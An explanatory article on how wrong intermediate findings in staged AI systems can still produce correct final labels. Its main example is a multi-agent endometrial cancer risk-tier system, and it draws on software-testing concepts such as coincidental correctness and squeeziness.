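# False-positive triggers that produce correct final labels in safety-critical AI

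## What is a false-positive trigger that ends in the right label?

Many automated systems make decisions in stages. An early component examines an input such as a scan, a tissue slide or a sensor reading and reports a finding, which a later component turns into a decision. A false finding usually leads to a wrong decision, but the decision may still be right if what is really there happens to call for the same one. Anyone who checks only the decisions will then count the case as a success. This matters in safety-critical work such as medicine, because the same false finding in another patient could lead to the wrong treatment.

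### Stages, triggers and labels

For example, a depot might send parcels by air or by road. An X-ray detector checks each parcel for lithium batteries. If it reports a battery, the parcel goes by road. If not, a scale weighs the parcel, and anything above 30 kilograms goes by road too. The rest go by air. The depot also bans gas canisters from its planes but relies on customers to declare them. If the detector mistakes an undeclared canister of camping gas for a battery, the parcel goes by road, which is the correct route because of the gas.

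The detector's report is an *intermediate result*, which an early stage of a system passes to a later one. "By road" is the *final label*, the decision that the system outputs. An intermediate result is a *trigger* if it activates a rule and so settles or strongly shapes the final label. The report of a battery is a trigger, but a weight of 12 kilograms is not, because it activates no rule. A *false-positive trigger* fires when the finding it reports is absent, as with the canister, and a *missed trigger* fails to fire when the finding is present.

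Judging any of these right or wrong requires a *reference label*, the answer the scorer treats as true. The depot needs two per parcel, one for what is inside and one for how the parcel should travel. The two right-or-wrong scores have four possible combinations.

| | Final label right | Final label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result right | The detector reports a real battery and the parcel goes by road | The detector reports a real battery, but a sorting fault puts the parcel on a plane |
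| Intermediate result wrong | The detector takes a gas canister for a battery and the parcel goes by road, where it belonged | The detector takes a box of cutlery for a battery and the parcel goes by road, though it could have flown |

A false-positive trigger that ends in the right label belongs in the lower left cell, where the step is wrong but the label is right. Software testers call such a run coincidentally correct. The cutlery, in the lower right cell, is a false positive in the everyday sense, where the final answer is wrong and someone suffers the consequences.

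The lower left cell also includes missed triggers that a later stage makes up for. Suppose the detector misses a battery in a 35-kilogram parcel, but the parcel still goes by road because of the weight measured at the scale. As with the canister, the step was wrong and the label was right, but this label is based on a true finding, the weight, rather than a false one.

Real systems have the same shape. Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EndoGov*, describe a system of that name that sorts endometrial cancers into tiers of risk, and they write its decision as

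D(x) = G(P(x), R)

x is the patient's data, and P is the set of components that extract findings from tissue slides, molecular tests and clinical records to produce the intermediate result, P(x). R is a set of 12 rules, G is the component that applies them, and D(x) is the final label. One of the findings in P(x), the tumour's molecular subtype, can act as a trigger that overrides lower-priority rules. Dai and colleagues found 12 false triggers in their system and report that all of them ended in the correct tier, so they fall in the lower left cell.

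Their audit also found missed triggers that ended in the right label. Of 212 patients whose tumours had one of two decisive subtypes, the system detected 201 and missed 11, but six of those 11 still received the right tier by another route through the rules. The final label was therefore right for 207 patients (97.6%), while the trigger was right for 201 (94.8%), so judging the detector by final labels alone overstates its accuracy.

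### What accuracy adds together

Ordinary accuracy is the share of final labels that match the reference, so it includes the whole left-hand column of the table. Suppose the depot handles 1,000 parcels. The report and the label are both right for 930, only the label is right for 20, only the report is right for 10, and both are wrong for 40. Accuracy is (930 + 20) / 1,000, or 95%. A second depot with 950 fully correct runs and no right labels that followed wrong reports would also score 95%. But the first depot's detector was wrong 60 times, and in a third of those cases the label was still right. If the label had been wrong in all 60, accuracy would have been 93%, even though the detector was no worse.

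*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes a more familiar problem with accuracy, using the search for plasma cells in bone marrow. These cells decide the diagnosis of a blood cancer but may make up only 1 to 15 percent of the cells in a sample, so a model can score well by classifying the other cells correctly and still fail on the plasma cells. The accuracy figure includes those errors, even though correct classifications far outnumber them, but it does not count a wrong step as an error when the final label is right.

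The reference label may also be wrong. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells, and Gitau points out that a majority vote turns this disagreement into a definite label, with no record that the cell was borderline. Medical ground truth is in this sense an agreed professional judgement. If the reference for the intermediate result is wrong and the detector was right, a sound run will be placed in the lower left cell of the table and its correct final label will look like luck.

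### Endometrial cancer: subtype, tier and treatment

Endometrial carcinoma is cancer of the lining of the womb. It caused about 97,000 deaths worldwide in 2020, with about 417,000 new cases, according to *ESGO–ESTRO–ESP guidelines for the management of patients with endometrial carcinoma* (Concin, Matias-Guiu and colleagues, 2025). These are the current joint guidelines of the European societies for gynaecological oncology (ESGO), radiotherapy (ESTRO) and pathology (ESP). For a tumour still confined to the womb, the standard operation removes the womb, fallopian tubes and ovaries, and surgeons also check lymph nodes for spread. Doctors then decide whether the patient needs further treatment to keep the cancer from coming back. That decision depends heavily on her *risk tier*, one of the ordered groups that guide treatment after surgery.

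Molecular subtype is one of the things that set the tier. There are four subtypes:

- POLEmut tumours have a harmful mutation in POLE, a gene for an enzyme that copies DNA. They accumulate a very large number of mutations, and the patients do extremely well, probably because the altered proteins provoke an immune response.
- MMRd tumours are mismatch repair deficient: they have lost part of the machinery that corrects copying errors in DNA. Their prognosis is intermediate.
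- p53abn tumours have an abnormal p53 protein and the worst prognosis.
- NSMP stands for "no specific molecular profile". It is the group left over when none of the other three findings is present, and its prognosis is intermediate overall.

Laboratories look for the POLE mutation by sequencing and for the other two abnormalities mainly by staining tissue with antibodies. When a tumour shows more than one, the guidelines give POLEmut precedence over MMRd, and MMRd over p53abn, so a tumour with both a POLE mutation and abnormal p53 counts as POLEmut. If the laboratory misses the mutation in such a tumour, the patient is put in the group with the worst prognosis instead of the group with the best.

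The remaining information comes from the cancer's stage and histology. Stage mainly describes how far the cancer has spread. In stages I and II it is confined to the womb, in stage III it has spread nearby, and in stage IV it has reached the lining of the bladder or bowel, or more distant sites. Histology is what the pathologist sees under the microscope, mainly the tissue type and grade. Grades 1 and 2 of the common endometrioid type are low-grade, while grade 3 endometrioid tumours are high-grade, as are serous, clear cell and several other aggressive types. Pathologists also record how deeply the tumour has grown into the muscle of the womb and whether it has entered lymph or blood vessels.

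Concin and colleagues define the tiers by the estimated risk that the cancer returns within five years.

| Tier | Five-year risk of recurrence | Examples | Main recommendation after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 8% | POLEmut at stage I or II; MMRd at stage IA | No further treatment |
| Intermediate | 8–14% | MMRd at stage IB | Consider brachytherapy (radiation from a source placed in the vagina); no treatment is also an option |
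| High-intermediate | 15–24% | MMRd, low-grade, grown into the cervix | External beam radiotherapy to the pelvis |
| High | 25% or more | p53abn grown into the muscle; stage III of any subtype except POLEmut | Radiotherapy and chemotherapy |

Another category, "uncertain", covers combinations with little data. The pocket edition, ESGO's *Management of Patients with Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026), keeps the same tiers and treatments.

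The *Supplementary appendix* to the guidelines (Concin, Matias-Guiu and Cibula, 2025) describes a high-grade endometrioid cancer that is confined to the womb but has invaded many vessels. Without molecular testing, it is high-risk. A POLE mutation makes it low-risk, mismatch repair deficiency makes it high-intermediate, and abnormal p53 leaves it high-risk. The guidelines also class an NSMP tumour of this description as high-risk. A system that mistook this NSMP tumour for one with abnormal p53 would still output the right tier, but a system that mistook it for one with a POLE mutation would change the patient's treatment from radiotherapy and chemotherapy to none.

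A wrong subtype can do harm even when the risk tier is right. At stage III, MMRd, NSMP and p53abn tumours are all high-risk, so confusing them doesn't change the tier. But for stage III MMRd tumours, Concin and colleagues advise doctors to consider supplementing chemotherapy with an immune checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that helps the immune system attack the tumour. Mismatch repair results also help identify patients who should receive genetic counselling for Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk. A final label that gives only the tier doesn't show these consequences of the subtype.

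### Older rules and current guidelines

EndoGov's 12 rules are older than these guidelines. Dai and colleagues compiled them from the 2021 edition and the 2022 guideline of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO). One researcher translated the tables into rules, and a second checked them. The European societies have since changed the basis of the tiers in two ways.

First, the current guidelines adopted the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics' 2023 staging system, which takes into account tumour type as well as spread. A grade 3 tumour that has grown into the muscle but not the cervix used to be stage I and is now stage IIC, so a rule about "stage II" covers different patients under the old and new systems. One of EndoGov's rules puts MMRd tumours of stage II or above in the high-intermediate tier. Applied to the new stages, it would include some stage IIC tumours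 that the current guidelines call intermediate.

The second change in the guidelines separates NSMP tumours that are high-grade or lack oestrogen receptors from those that are low-grade and receptor-positive. Three retrospective analyses, which Concin and colleagues cite in the appendix, found a poor prognosis for the first group. Bogani and Caruso (2026), in *Integrating molecular classification into endometrial cancer management*, accordingly count five subtypes. EndoGov's rules have no condition for oestrogen receptors.

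Set side by side, the rules in EndoGov and the 2025 guidelines disagree about several kinds of patient.

| Tumour | EndoGov's rules | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| POLEmut, stage III | Low | Uncertain |
| p53abn, stage IA, no growth into the muscle | High-intermediate | Uncertain; further treatment generally not recommended |
| MMRd, low-grade, stage IA, no vessel invasion | Intermediate | Low |
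| NSMP, low-grade, receptor-negative, shallow growth into the muscle | Low | High |
| NSMP, grade 3 endometrioid, shallow growth into the muscle | Intermediate | High |

Age does not explain every row. *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer* reports that the 2021 guidelines placed POLEmut tumours in the low tier only up to stage II. EndoGov's POLE rule has no stage limit, a gap that comes from the compilation. The broad direction for early tumours, however, was already there in 2021. *Clinicopathologic vs. Molecular Integrated Prognostication of Endometrial Carcinoma by European Guidelines* describes a proposal for more treatment in the p53abn group and less in the POLE group, regardless of the traditional risk factors.

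The last row of the table is relevant to the lower left cell. Suppose a system reports p53abn for that grade 3 NSMP tumour. Under EndoGov's rules, the false trigger moves the patient from intermediate to high, and the final label is wrong. Under the 2025 guidelines, both subtypes lead to the high tier, so the same mistake ends in the right label.

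## What happened in the endometrial cancer study?

Dai and colleagues found twelve false triggers in their April 2026 study, all in NSMP patients. EndoGov reported abnormal p53 in eight of them, mismatch repair deficiency in three and a POLE mutation in one. The study's figures leave some doubt about where these false findings came from and whether all twelve patients ended in the right tier.

### From test results to a risk tier

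EndoGov has three specialist agents that each handle one kind of evidence. The pathology agent compares a digitised tissue slide with an average profile of each tumour type and grade. The molecular agent reports the subtype, and the clinical agent works out the stage from the patient's records. Each fills in a fixed form without seeing the other two. A chair agent collects the forms and looks for matching rules.

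| Priority | Finding | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLEmut | Low |
| 2 | p53abn | High |
| 2 | p53abn, stage IA, no growth into the muscle (exception to the rule above) | High-intermediate |
| 3 | MMRd, stage II or above | High-intermediate |
| 4 | Stage III or above | High |
| 4 | Serous, clear cell or undifferentiated tumour | High |
| 4 | Stage IVB | High |
| 10 | NSMP, stage IA, endometrioid grade 1 or 2 | Low |
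| 10 | NSMP, stage IB or grade 3 | Intermediate |
| 10 | MMRd, stage IA or IB | Intermediate |
| 10 | MMRd with vessel invasion or deep growth into the muscle | High-intermediate |
| 10 | No other rule matches | The chair agent decides |

Rules with priorities 1 to 4 form what Dai and colleagues call the hard path. A matching rule fixes the tier. If several match, the one with the lowest priority number applies, and in a tie the system chooses the higher tier. The hard path set the tier for 279 of the study's 541 patients. For the other 262, a fixed mapping based on the guideline tables proposed a tier, and a language model, GPT-4o, reasoned over extracts from the guidelines when confidence in that tier was low. The language model cannot change a hard-path result.

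The hard path is for patients such as one woman whose tumour had a POLE mutation but looked like an aggressive serous cancer under the microscope. A conventional model that blended all the evidence classified her as high-risk. EndoGov applied the POLE rule and classified her as low-risk, as the guidelines require.

A final component, the validator, recomputes the tier from the completed forms and corrects any label that breaks a matching rule. It caught all 26 deliberately faulty cases in a stress test. But it assumes the subtype on the form is correct, so it cannot detect a false one.

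### DNA evidence and the RNA fallback

The molecular agent can find the subtype in two ways. The first, which Dai and colleagues call DNA-direct detection, applies when the patient's records contain results for POLE, mismatch repair or p53. The agent reads the subtype from those results, following the guidelines' order of precedence, and reports NSMP if it finds none of the three abnormalities.

Without such results, the agent uses RNA, the molecules that cells copy from active genes. A pretrained model called scGPT converts the RNA measurements into a list of numbers, and the agent picks the subtype whose average list among the training patients is most similar. This evidence is indirect because a POLE mutation is a change in the DNA, and RNA shows only its effects on the activity of other genes.

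The final label was right for 98.6% of the 365 patients the study counts as DNA-direct and 85.2% of the 176 it counts as RNA fallback. On its own, matching RNA to the averages found the right subtype in only 9.1% of patients, which is worse than picking one of the four subtypes at random.

Three gynaecological oncologists reviewed 20 of the system's cases and asked for a more prominent flag on those that relied on RNA. They gave the POLE and p53abn overrides full marks for trustworthiness, because each decision cited its rule and the guideline behind it. The citation shows that the rule is sound, but not that the finding that triggered it is true.

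### The trigger audit

The 541 patients come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection of tumour data. By the study's main count, 48 tumours were POLEmut, 147 MMRd, 158 p53abn and 188 NSMP. EndoGov put 510 of the patients (94.3%) in the right tier, compared with 90.4% for the best neural network that Dai and colleagues tested.

The audit of missed triggers covered the 212 patients whose tumours were POLEmut or p53abn, the two subtypes that Dai and colleagues treat as decisive. The system missed 11 triggers, and five of those misses resulted in the wrong tier.

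The twelve false triggers amount to about 6% of the NSMP patients. Nine of them appear to have determined the patient's tier, based on a log of which rules fired. The p53abn rule fired 166 times, eight more than the 158 true cases, and the POLE rule fired 49 times, one more than the 48 true cases. The hard-path rule for MMRd decided no cases, so the three false MMRd findings had no such effect.

The p53abn rule normally outputs "high". That output is correct for an NSMP patient only if she belongs in the high tier for another reason, such as an advanced stage. Dai and colleagues say that the false subtype "happens to align with the true risk tier", but they do not give the stage, histology or tier of the twelve patients. They add that "this coincidence should not be extrapolated", because a false p53abn trigger in a low-risk NSMP patient would lead to over-treatment.

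These twelve are only the errors in the molecular step. The pathology agent's best match for tumour type was right in 82% of 530 patients and wrong in about 95. Since the whole cohort had only 31 wrong final labels, at least 60 of the patients with a wrong match must still have received the right risk tier. Many of these errors probably had no effect, because the stage or a molecular rule determined the tier. In one case that the study traces, a grade 2 tumour partly resembled the grade 3 profile, and the pathology agent suggested high-intermediate risk. The chair agent applied the guideline entry for low-grade NSMP tumours at stage IA and correctly assigned low risk.

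### Two rates of rule violation

Dai and colleagues also measured how often the system broke a decisive rule. Their basic measure, the logic-violation rate, is

LVR = (triggered patients whose final label differs from the tier the rule requires) / (all triggered patients)

The conditional version, C-LVR, covers only triggers that reached the rule layer. It was 0.93% because the system wrongly applied the stage IA exception to two patients with abnormal p53. The end-to-end version, E2E-LVR, counts patients whose trigger the system missed and whose final label was wrong. It was 2.4%, or five of the 212 patients in the audit.

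Neither C-LVR nor E2E-LVR counts a false trigger that ends in the right label. Suppose an NSMP patient belongs in the high tier because her cancer is at stage III, but the system wrongly reports p53abn. This isn't a violation under C-LVR, because the system outputs "high" as the p53abn rule requires, or under E2E-LVR, because the system missed no trigger.

If the patient is low-risk instead, the system still outputs "high", which obeys the p53abn rule and misses no high-risk patient. Her case again counts as faultless in both rates, and the error would appear only in the accuracy figure, even though she now faces radiotherapy and chemotherapy that she does not need.

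False triggers can slightly improve C-LVR by enlarging its denominator. Dai and colleagues give the denominator as 224 patients, but two violations among 224 would be 0.89%. The published 0.93% is consistent with a denominator of 215, the total number of times the POLE and p53abn rules fired, including the nine false triggers. Without those nine, the rate would be 0.97%.

In a control experiment, Dai and colleagues gave the evidence to GPT-4o alone and applied the rules to its answers afterwards. C-LVR fell to zero, but only 52.9% of the labels were right, so a low C-LVR is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

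### Figures that disagree

Dai and colleagues write in their discussion that all 12 patients with false triggers received the correct final label, but in their results they write that 11 of the 12 did. They give the same breakdown of eight, three and one in both passages, without mentioning the discrepancy.

The source of the false findings is also unclear. The results passage attributes them to RNA inference, but the study's patient counts and published specificities suggest that they all came from DNA-direct detection. The 365 DNA-direct patients are the 353 true POLEmut, MMRd and p53abn cases plus twelve NSMP cases, which Dai and colleagues say took that route because direct results were available. The other 176 of the 188 NSMP cases are the RNA patients. The specificities for DNA-direct detection correspond to one false POLEmut finding, three false MMRd findings and eight false p53abn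 findings, or twelve in total.

How to prevent the errors depends on which route produced them. If RNA inference caused them, testing more patients directly should remove most of them. If they arose on the DNA route, more testing of the same kind would not help, and referring only RNA-based cases to a doctor would miss all twelve. In that case, though, at least seven of the twelve must have had correct final labels, because only five final labels on that route were wrong.

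The audit of the 212 trigger cases does not match either account well. It lists eight false triggers, but the other passages imply nine for POLEmut and p53abn together. It also lists 11 missed triggers, although according to the results, DNA-direct detection found every true POLEmut, MMRd and p53abn case. The total of 212 is also odd, because the main count has only 206 patients with the two decisive subtypes.

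The most likely explanation is that the study used more than one set of reference labels. Part of its molecular evaluation uses subtypes from PanCanAtlas, a later TCGA project that compared many cancers. Those labels give 162 p53abn tumours among 530 patients, whereas the main count gives 158 among all 541. A subset cannot contain more p53abn tumours than the whole cohort unless the labels differ. The 11 missed triggers and the 12 false ones may come from comparisons with different reference labels.

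### What counted as correct

To audit triggers, Dai and colleagues say they recovered the true subtype from "merged biomarker fields", using the same order of precedence as the molecular agent. If the agent reads those same fields, it will always agree with the reference, so perfect sensitivity is no achievement. But it would also produce no false triggers, so a false trigger on the DNA route requires a reference from another source.

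TCGA's own classification may explain some of the eight "false" p53abn triggers. *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer* explains that p53abn and NSMP are clinical stand-ins for two groups that TCGA defined by copy number, meaning how many stretches of DNA the tumour has duplicated or lost. The laboratory stain for p53 does not measure copy number, and neither does sequencing of its gene, TP53, which Concin and colleagues recommend when the stain is unclear. A tumour with abnormal p53 and few copy-number changes would therefore be p53abn by the laboratory test and NSMP by TCGA's grouping. If a trigger was counted as false for this reason, the detector made no mistake about p53.

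The reference tiers raise a similar problem. Dai and colleagues do not say who assigned them for the TCGA patients, but they report that "after guideline mapping" nearly all POLEmut patients share one tier, as do nearly all p53abn patients. This suggests that the reference tiers came from applying guideline tables to the subtype. A further experiment supports this, since accuracy remained at 100% for POLEmut and p53abn patients but fell to 25.4% for NSMP when Dai and colleagues limited retrieval from the guidelines to the executable rules.

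If so, the agreement for true triggers is partly circular. The system outputs "high" because the tumour is p53abn, and the reference is "high" for the same reason. This is less of a problem for the false triggers, because the reference tier would follow from NSMP and the system's tier from another subtype, so the two need not match. But a "correct" label then means only that two branches of the guidelines led to the same tier, not that the patient's later health confirmed the choice.

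The reference tiers may also depart from the guidelines. Dai and colleagues describe an NSMP patient with a grade 2, stage IB tumour and no vessel invasion, and call high-intermediate the correct tier. The tier is intermediate under their own rule for NSMP at stage IB and under ESGO's *Endometrial Cancer Pocket Guidelines* (2021), which summarise the edition that EndoGov encodes. EndoGov's rules also differ from that edition in places. For example, a p53abn tumour at stage IA that has not grown into the muscle is intermediate risk under the 2021 guidelines but high-intermediate under EndoGov. A list of the twelve patients with their stage, histology and reference tier would show whether any of the matches depends on one of these differences.

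Survival data provide a check on EndoGov's tiers that does not depend on the guidelines. Among 537 patients with follow-up, each step up in tier was associated with about twice the risk of death at any given time (hazard ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.60 to 2.52). The tiers as a whole therefore help predict survival, but an average over 537 patients cannot show that a particular twelve were in the right tier.

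### The external test

Dai and colleagues also ran EndoGov on 95 patients from another public collection, the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), without adjusting it to the new data. It put 80 (84.2%) in the right tier. For this test, they acknowledge that the reference tiers came from the same guidelines as the rules, which makes the test partly circular for hard-path cases.

The system reported the wrong subtype for 20 of the 95 patients. Of those 20, 15 received the wrong tier and 5 received the correct one. Every patient with a correct subtype received the correct tier. In the TCGA cohort, by contrast, at least 11 of the 12 false triggers reportedly led to the correct label.

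The errors were mostly false negatives rather than false positives. Most of the 15 patients had p53abn tumours that the system misclassified as NSMP, so the p53abn rule didn't fire and the soft path classified them by their other features. Fourteen of the 15 were high-risk patients whom the system placed in a lower tier, which could lead to too little treatment. The system identified only 13 of the cohort's 27 high-risk patients.

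When a p53abn trigger is missed or false, the patient usually ends up in the right tier only if something else, such as stage III disease, already makes them high-risk. Few of the misread patients in the external cohort had another such factor.

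## How can a wrong intermediate result lead to the right output?

A later step usually has far fewer possible outputs than inputs. EndoGov's rules take a tumour's subtype, stage, histology, grade and a few other findings, and return one of four tiers. Four subtypes and five stages (IA, IB, II, III and IV) make 20 combinations, so many combinations must share a tier. Two inputs *collide* when a step turns both into the same output. If the true finding and the false one collide, the error disappears before it reaches the final label, which is called *masking*.

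Such rules are partly meant to give different findings the same label, because they group patients who need the same treatment. As a result, a reader cannot tell from the label alone which of those findings the system started from.

### From a fault to a failure

Software testers have studied this problem for decades. Timothy Budd coined the term *coincidental correctness* in a 1980 dissertation, for altered programs that give the right answer although the code is wrong. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, use a standard model in which a mistake in the code causes a wrong output only if three things happen in order:

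1. The program reaches the faulty line.
2. The line infects the program's state, meaning that it leaves a wrong value in memory.
3. The wrong value propagates to the output.

If the program reaches the faulty line but the line still produces the right value, the run is *weakly* coincidentally correct. If the value is wrong but the output is still right, the run is *strongly* coincidentally correct. "Coincidentally correct" without a qualifier usually means the strong form.

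Their example is a short program that should return the median of three numbers, x, y and z.

```
m = z
if y < z:
    if x < y:      m = y
    elif x < z:    m = y    # wrong: should be m = x
else:
    if x > y:      m = y
    elif x > z:    m = x
return m
```

With the inputs 2, 1, 3, the program reaches the faulty line, which copies y instead of x into m, and returns 1 instead of 2. With 3, 3, 5, it reaches the same line, but x and y are both 3, so m is right and the run is weakly correct. This program cannot produce a strong case, because m doesn't change after the faulty line and any wrong value in it is returned.

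A wrong intermediate result can lead to the right output when a later step discards the difference. *Squeeziness* (Clark and Hierons, 2011) gives an example in which the intended program adds 2 to x, but the faulty version multiplies x by 3. Both programs then replace any positive result with its remainder after division by 4. For an input of 3, the intermediate values are 5 and 9, and both leave a remainder of 1. The outputs also match for every larger odd number, because the two intermediate values differ by a multiple of 4. The faulty program's output is wrong for positive even numbers and for −5, where both programs skip the division and the intended one returns −3 while the faulty one returns −15.

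In a staged AI system, the fault is a weakness in the detector, such as a poor boundary between p53abn and NSMP tumours. Infection occurs when the wrong subtype is entered on the form, and propagation occurs when that error leads to the wrong tier. A false-positive trigger that ends in the right label is therefore a strong case, because the subtype is wrong but the tier is right. If the weak detector happens to report the right subtype, the case is weak, and an audit of the intermediate results would find no error.

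Coincidentally correct runs also make faults harder to find. The debugging method Tarantula scores each line of code by how often failing tests run it compared with passing ones. In Abou Assi and colleagues' example, one of six tests fails. The faulty line scores 0.83 when the coincidentally correct 3, 3, 5 test is included and 1.0, the maximum, when it is left out. Engineers who look for a weak detector by studying only wrong final labels have the same problem, because every masked error is counted as a correct result for the detector.

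A later version of the three-step model adds a fourth condition, that someone must look at the part of the output that is wrong. This matters for EndoGov because it stores the matched rule and the source of the molecular finding alongside each tier, so a false p53abn finding remains in the record even when the tier is right. A doctor who reads only the tier will not see it.

### How much information a stage discards

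The simplest measure of how much a step tends to mask errors is the *domain-to-range ratio*, the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs. Suppose a variable can take the values 1 to 5. A step that copies it has a ratio of 5/5, or 1, and masks no errors. A step with only two possible outputs has a ratio of 5/2, or 2.5. If that step turns 3, 4 and 5 into 1, a 4 that should have been a 3 still produces the correct output.

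The ratio doesn't reflect how the inputs are divided among the outputs. Clark and Hierons compare two functions that each have six inputs and two outputs, so both have a ratio of 3. The first function sends five inputs to one output and the sixth to the other, so 10 of the 15 possible pairs of inputs share an output. The second sends three inputs to each output, so only 6 pairs do.

To capture the difference, Clark and Hierons proposed a measure they call *squeeziness*:

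Sq(f) = H(I) − H(O)

H(I) is the entropy of the inputs to a function f, and H(O) is the entropy of its outputs. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits, and two have an entropy of 1 bit. Squeeziness is therefore the amount of information that the function discards. If n inputs are equally likely and mᵢ of them lead to output i, it simplifies to

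Sq(f) = (1/n) Σ mᵢ log₂ mᵢ

This gives 1.93 bits for the five-and-one split and 1.58 bits for the even split. In Clark and Hierons' simulations with randomly generated groupings, squeeziness had a correlation above 0.96 with the probability that two random inputs collide. The domain-to-range ratio's correlation with that probability ranged from 0.58 to 0.89.

Squeeziness works less well for comparing functions with different numbers of inputs. Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019), in *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, showed that its correlation with collisions could then fall to around zero. When they divided Squeeziness by H(I) to get the share of information lost, the correlation rose above 0.92 in all their simulations. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) used small artificial changes to code to estimate how often errors disappeared in software rather than in simulated groupings.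 These estimates had a strong rank correlation with normalised Squeeziness for the whole system.

### The same mistake at two cancer stages

EndoGov has few enough rules to work through by hand. The table shows the tier for each subtype in two kinds of patient with an endometrioid tumour and no vessel invasion, using the priorities that Dai and colleagues list.

| Subtype on the form | Stage III | Stage IA, grade 1 or 2 |
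|---|---|---|
| POLEmut | Low | Low |
| MMRd | High-intermediate | Intermediate |
| p53abn | High | High (high-intermediate without growth into the muscle) |
| NSMP | High | Low |

If the system mistakes an NSMP tumour for p53abn, the error is masked at stage III but raises the tier at stage IA.

Squeeziness is the same in these two situations. If the four subtypes are equally likely, H(I) is 2 bits. In both columns, two subtypes share a tier and the other two have a tier each, so the outputs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. H(O) is therefore 1.5 bits, a loss of 0.5 bits, or a quarter of the information. But the subtypes that share a tier are p53abn and NSMP at stage III, and POLEmut and NSMP at stage IA. If a detector's only error were to report NSMP tumours as p53abn, every error would be masked at stage III and none at stage IA. If it reported them as POLEmut instead, the pattern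 would reverse, and stage III patients with NSMP tumours would drop from "high" to "low".

More realistic frequencies do not solve the problem. With the proportions in Dai and colleagues' main cohort, the loss is about 0.64 bits for the stage III column and 0.32 bits for the stage IA column, because p53abn is much more common than POLEmut. These figures describe how often two randomly chosen patients would be hard to tell apart by tier. To predict masking, one also needs to know which mistakes the detector makes and in which patients:

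share of errors masked = Σ q(s, t, z) × [G(s, z) = G(t, z)]

Here s is the true subtype, t is the reported one, and z is the patient's other findings, which the formula assumes are right. G is the rule layer, q is the share of all subtype errors that have this combination of s, t and z, and the bracket equals 1 if the two tiers match and 0 otherwise. Squeeziness depends on G and on how common each input is, but not on q.

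The result also depends on which rules the system actually applies. The MMRd rule is listed as having priority over the stage III rule, so the table gives MMRd "high-intermediate". But the MMRd rule decided no cases in the study, so the running system may have put these patients in the high tier, as the current European guidelines do. In that case, three subtypes share the high tier at stage III, and the information loss, assuming equal subtype frequencies, rises from 0.5 to 1.19 bits.

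### Three routes to the right label

When two rules output the same tier, a correct label can hide the fact that it rests entirely on a false finding. If the system reports a stage IA, low-grade NSMP tumour as POLEmut, the POLE rule outputs "low". The NSMP rule would also have output "low", but it does not match in this run because the form lists the wrong subtype. Similarly, the depot decided to send the gas canister by road because of a battery that was not there.

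A second rule can also reach the same answer from a true finding. When the system reports a stage III NSMP tumour as p53abn, the p53abn rule outputs "high", but the rule for stage III and above matches too. If an auditor deleted the false subtype and reran the rules, the tier would still be "high". EndoGov similarly has a separate rule that classifies serous, clear cell and undifferentiated tumours as high-risk. In the POLEmut example, deleting the subtype leaves no specific rule that matches, so the chair agent decides the case.

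The remaining route is for two errors to cancel. EndoGov's rules class a p53abn tumour at stage IA that has not grown into the muscle as high-intermediate. If the system mistakes only the subtype, for MMRd, the tier becomes "intermediate", and if it mistakes only the stage, for II, the tier becomes "high". If it makes both mistakes, the rule for MMRd at stage II or above outputs "high-intermediate", which is correct. Fixing only one error would therefore make the label wrong. Squeeziness does not cover such cases, because Clark and colleagues assume that the program contains a single error.

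The rules allow a guess at which routes EndoGov's 12 false triggers took, although the patients' stages are unknown. Any of the eight false p53abn findings that correctly ended in "high" probably had independent support, because NSMP alone does not make a tumour high-risk. The one false POLE finding could have matched the correct label only through a collision, because the only other rule that outputs "low" is the one for early, low-grade NSMP tumours. The three false MMRd findings could have taken either route.

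### How often software masks errors

Published estimates of masking in software vary widely. Abou Assi and colleagues summarise an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who planted 148 faults in ten Java programs. Of 19,873 tests, 15.7% were strongly coincidentally correct and 56.4% weakly so. The rate depended heavily on the fault. For 41 of the faulty versions, no tests were strongly coincidentally correct, while for one version 3,133 of 3,155 were. That exceeds the 3,120 given for the whole study, so the overall figures are presumably averages over versions.

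Abou Assi and colleagues studied Defects4J, which contains 395 real defects from six Java projects, along with the developers' fixes and tests. For each defect, they added one check that recorded whether a test reached the faulty code and another that compared the resulting values with those the fixed code would produce. They found 930 failing tests, 35,466 strong cases and 56,274 weak ones. There were 38.1 strong cases for every failing test.

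One project, the Closure compiler, accounts for much of that ratio, which falls to 7.2 without it. The share of strong cases among tests that entered the faulty method barely changes, from 30% with Closure to 31% without it.

Masking was more common in tests that ran more of the program. Closure's tests each ran 734 methods on average, compared with nine in the project with the smallest tests. Strong cases also tended to follow longer paths from the fault to the output than failing tests did, with more conditions, divisions and remainders, which can produce the same result from different values.

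Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) got a very different result from the same collection of defects in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*. Failed error propagation is another name for strong coincidental correctness. They generated up to about 1,000 tests for each faulty method, ran the faulty and fixed versions side by side, and compared the values at matching points. They found no masked errors in 258,372 runs of single methods. About 54% of the runs produced a visible difference, and in the rest the fault had not changed any value they compared.

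| Study | Faults | What the researchers checked | Masked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abou Assi and colleagues | 395 real defects | The projects' own tests | 38% of tests that reached the defect |
| Jahangirova and colleagues, single methods | Real defects in 329 methods | Everything visible outside the method | 0 of 258,372 runs |
| Jahangirova and colleagues, single methods | 1,125 artificial faults | Everything visible outside the method | 3.7% of runs |
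| Jahangirova and colleagues, whole program | 22 real defects in Closure | The program's output file | 60 of 528 runs (11.4%) |

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers looked for errors. A project's own test may check only one value, so it can pass even if another value is still wrong at the end. Abou Assi and colleagues count this as a strong case. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method, so they would have counted the same error as detected.

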